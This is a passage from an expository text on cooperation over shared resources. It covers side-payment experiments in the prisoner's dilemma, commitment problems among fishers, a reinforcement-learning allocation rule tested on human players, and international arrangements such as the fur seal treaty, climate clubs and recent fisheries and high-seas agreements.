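Each person sets the price the other faces. If the rancher names a compensation of 8, the farmer wants him to keep 4 cattle and can bring this about by naming a charge of only 4. Because the numbers differ, the rancher pays the penalty, and he would have done better to name 4 as well. Both are content with their numbers only when they both name 6. The rancher then keeps 3 cattle and pays the farmer 18, which leaves each of them with 9.

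A simpler version for the prisoner's dilemma lets each player promise to pay the other for cooperating. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) tested it in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* with 144 people who each played 25 rounds. In one of their three games, the first player gets 40 and the second gets 52 if both cooperate, while they get 28 and 24 if both defect. The first player gets 52 by defecting while the other cooperates, and the second gets 60 by doing the same. If the first player promises 12 and the second promises 16, neither gains by defecting as long as the other cooperates.

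In the three games tested by Charness and colleagues, players cooperated 11 to 18 per cent of the time without promises of payment and 43 to 68 per cent of the time with them. An earlier test by Andreoni and Varian (1999) found a rise from 26 to 50 per cent. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, mutual cooperation was most common when both players promised the same amount. It was also more common when the payments narrowed the gap between their final earnings than when they widened it.

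These experiments allowed only one kind of promise. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) models players who can make any binding promise to pay, including promises that depend on their own actions. With two players, this often prevents the best outcome, even if both have full information and contracts cost nothing. Each player would rather pay the other to hold back while taking a lot himself.

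Restraint can be hard to agree on even when only two fishers share a bay. At the efficient level of fishing, they would earn 1,800 each. But the first fisher can commit himself to working exactly 72 boat-days by promising to pay the second a ruinous sum if he works any other number. The second could then earn at most 576 by fishing alongside him, so the first offers him slightly more than that to stay in port and keeps almost 2,880. The second fisher could do the same to the first. To stop both from trying, an agreement would have to give them about 2,880 each, or 5,760 in total, but the bay can yield only 3,600.

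Jackson and Wilkie show that some two-player games avoid this problem, including some prisoner's dilemmas, though small changes in the payoffs can determine whether a game does. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes survive more often when two players take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time.

Efficient outcomes are much easier to support with three or more players. Suppose each of the nine fishers promises to pay a large sum to every one of the others if he works more than 6⅔ boat-days. In a group of two, the other fisher could cancel this promise by offering to hand the money back. In a group of nine, a fisher who tried to cancel another's promise would receive one payment but have to refund all eight. The promises therefore bind, and the nine can reach 60 boat-days. But they may not, because Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three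 or more players, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when such promises are allowed. Their result also assumes that groups of players do not act together. If eight fishers could jointly cancel the ninth's promise, it would no longer bind, as in the two-fisher bay.

Two fishers can get the same benefit by bringing in an outsider to hold deposits. Each leaves a sum with the harbourmaster and forfeits it if he exceeds his limit. If the sum is large enough, both keep to their limits and get their money back. In the bay of nine, a deposit of a little over 711 each would be enough. However, a court or harbourmaster has to know how much each of them fished.

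### Sharing according to restraint

Another approach is to let one manager hand out the resource and give less to people who did not help maintain it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to look for a good rule of this kind and tested it on people.

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round the manager hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool holds at most 200, and once it is empty it stays empty. If the manager hands out all 200, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool, so together they can keep about 57 each round. A player who wants more can keep his whole share of 50 and hope that the others return enough to refill the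 pool.

The researchers first tried three fixed rules with 40 groups each, for 40 rounds:

- Under equal shares, everyone received a quarter of the pool, whatever they had returned. Most pools quickly ran out, and only 5 per cent of groups reached the last round with all four players still receiving anything.
- Under proportional shares, players received units in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round. The pool lasted to the end in 60 per cent of groups, but never with all four players. Anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, and so had nothing to return.
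- With an even mixture of the two rules, 30 per cent of groups finished with all four players.

To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained computer programs to imitate people who had played several hundred earlier games. They then trained another program to play the manager using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The manager's reward was the total that the simulated players kept.

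When this program managed 40 new groups of people, the players kept about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares. The pool lasted to the end in 65 per cent of groups, and in just over half of those all four players were still taking part. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under proportional shares. It was even lower under equal shares, but only because nobody earned much.

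The program gave more equal shares when the pool was full and, when it was low, favoured players who returned a lot. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for only one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. Proportional shares work like a grim trigger, while the program's approach is closer to the four bad seasons that would deter a cheat in the bay.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that behaves in a similar way. If the pool holds R units, a share w of it goes to everyone equally and the rest goes out in proportion to what players returned, where

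w = (R/200)²².

The high exponent makes the rule strict until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 units when the pool holds 200, about 15 at 190, about 4 at 180 and almost nothing at 150. When the researchers tried weaker versions on the simulated players, those who came back received too little to participate properly again.

In a second experiment, groups under the formula kept about as much as groups under the program, and shared it more equally. A retrained version of the program later produced slightly higher total earnings than the formula, but again less equality. Players thought the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The comparison of opinions was uneven, though, because the researchers explained how the formula worked but told players only the program's aim.

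In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, each ending at an unpredictable time. Their earnings rose from game to game under the retrained program and fell under proportional shares.

Redistribution worked in this game because it depended on what players had done. Equal shares, the most generous rule, destroyed the pool fastest. But the manager had powers that few fisheries managers have. It had an exact record of what each player returned, no newcomers could enter, and players could take only what it gave them. The players were also online volunteers from Britain and the United States playing for small sums, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge in part.

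### Commons between states

No manager allocates fish on the high seas, and nobody can force a country to sign a treaty. Countries can also leave treaties they have signed, which makes large agreements fragile. A voluntary profit-sharing pool in the bay has the same weakness. A member of the full pool would earn 1,600 instead of 400 by leaving, and smaller pools are also unstable.

A treaty can change this by paying countries for restraint and by making it costly to stay out. The North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911 did both. Seals bred on islands that belonged mainly to the United States and Russia, but Canadian and Japanese crews shot them at sea, where many of the bodies sank. Canada and Japan agreed to stop, and in return each received 15 per cent of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land. The members also refused to import skins from seals killed at sea. The herds recovered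 over the following decades, and the arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

Few countries hunted seals, and a sealskin was easy to trace. Greenhouse gases come from every country, so the temptation to let others cut emissions is much stronger. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, hardly any country did more than its own interest required without the tariff, but a small tariff brought most regions into a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Much higher carbon prices were difficult to sustain. In the bay, the penalty for leaving the full pool would have to be at least 1,200.

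No such club exists yet. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it coordinates policies for cleaner industry and does not penalise outsiders. The European Union's carbon border charge is closer to the idea. Since January 2026 it has applied to the emissions from making imported steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods. The EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, which gives other governments a reason to collect the money themselves. But the charge covers only these goods when they are sold to the EU, so it is a much weaker penalty than a tariff on all imports.

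The World Trade Organization's agreement on fisheries subsidies came into force in September 2025. It bans government support for illegal fishing, for fishing of overfished stocks unless the support is designed to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Countries that have accepted it can bring complaints against each other through the WTO. It does not cover the broader subsidies that help fleets grow too large, because governments could not agree on rules for them. The agreement will lapse if governments do not adopt wider rules within four years of its start, unless they decide to keep it.

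The high seas treaty came into force in January 2026. It lets its members create protected areas in waters beyond any country's control, by a three-quarters vote if they cannot all agree. A single country cannot block a protected area, though it can in many of the regional organisations that manage high seas fishing. Under the treaty, richer members also pay into a fund for poorer ones, as part of sharing the benefits from the genes of marine life, but these payments do not depend on how much anyone fishes. The regional organisations still set catch limits, and the treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it, even if their boats fish in the areas its members want to protect.
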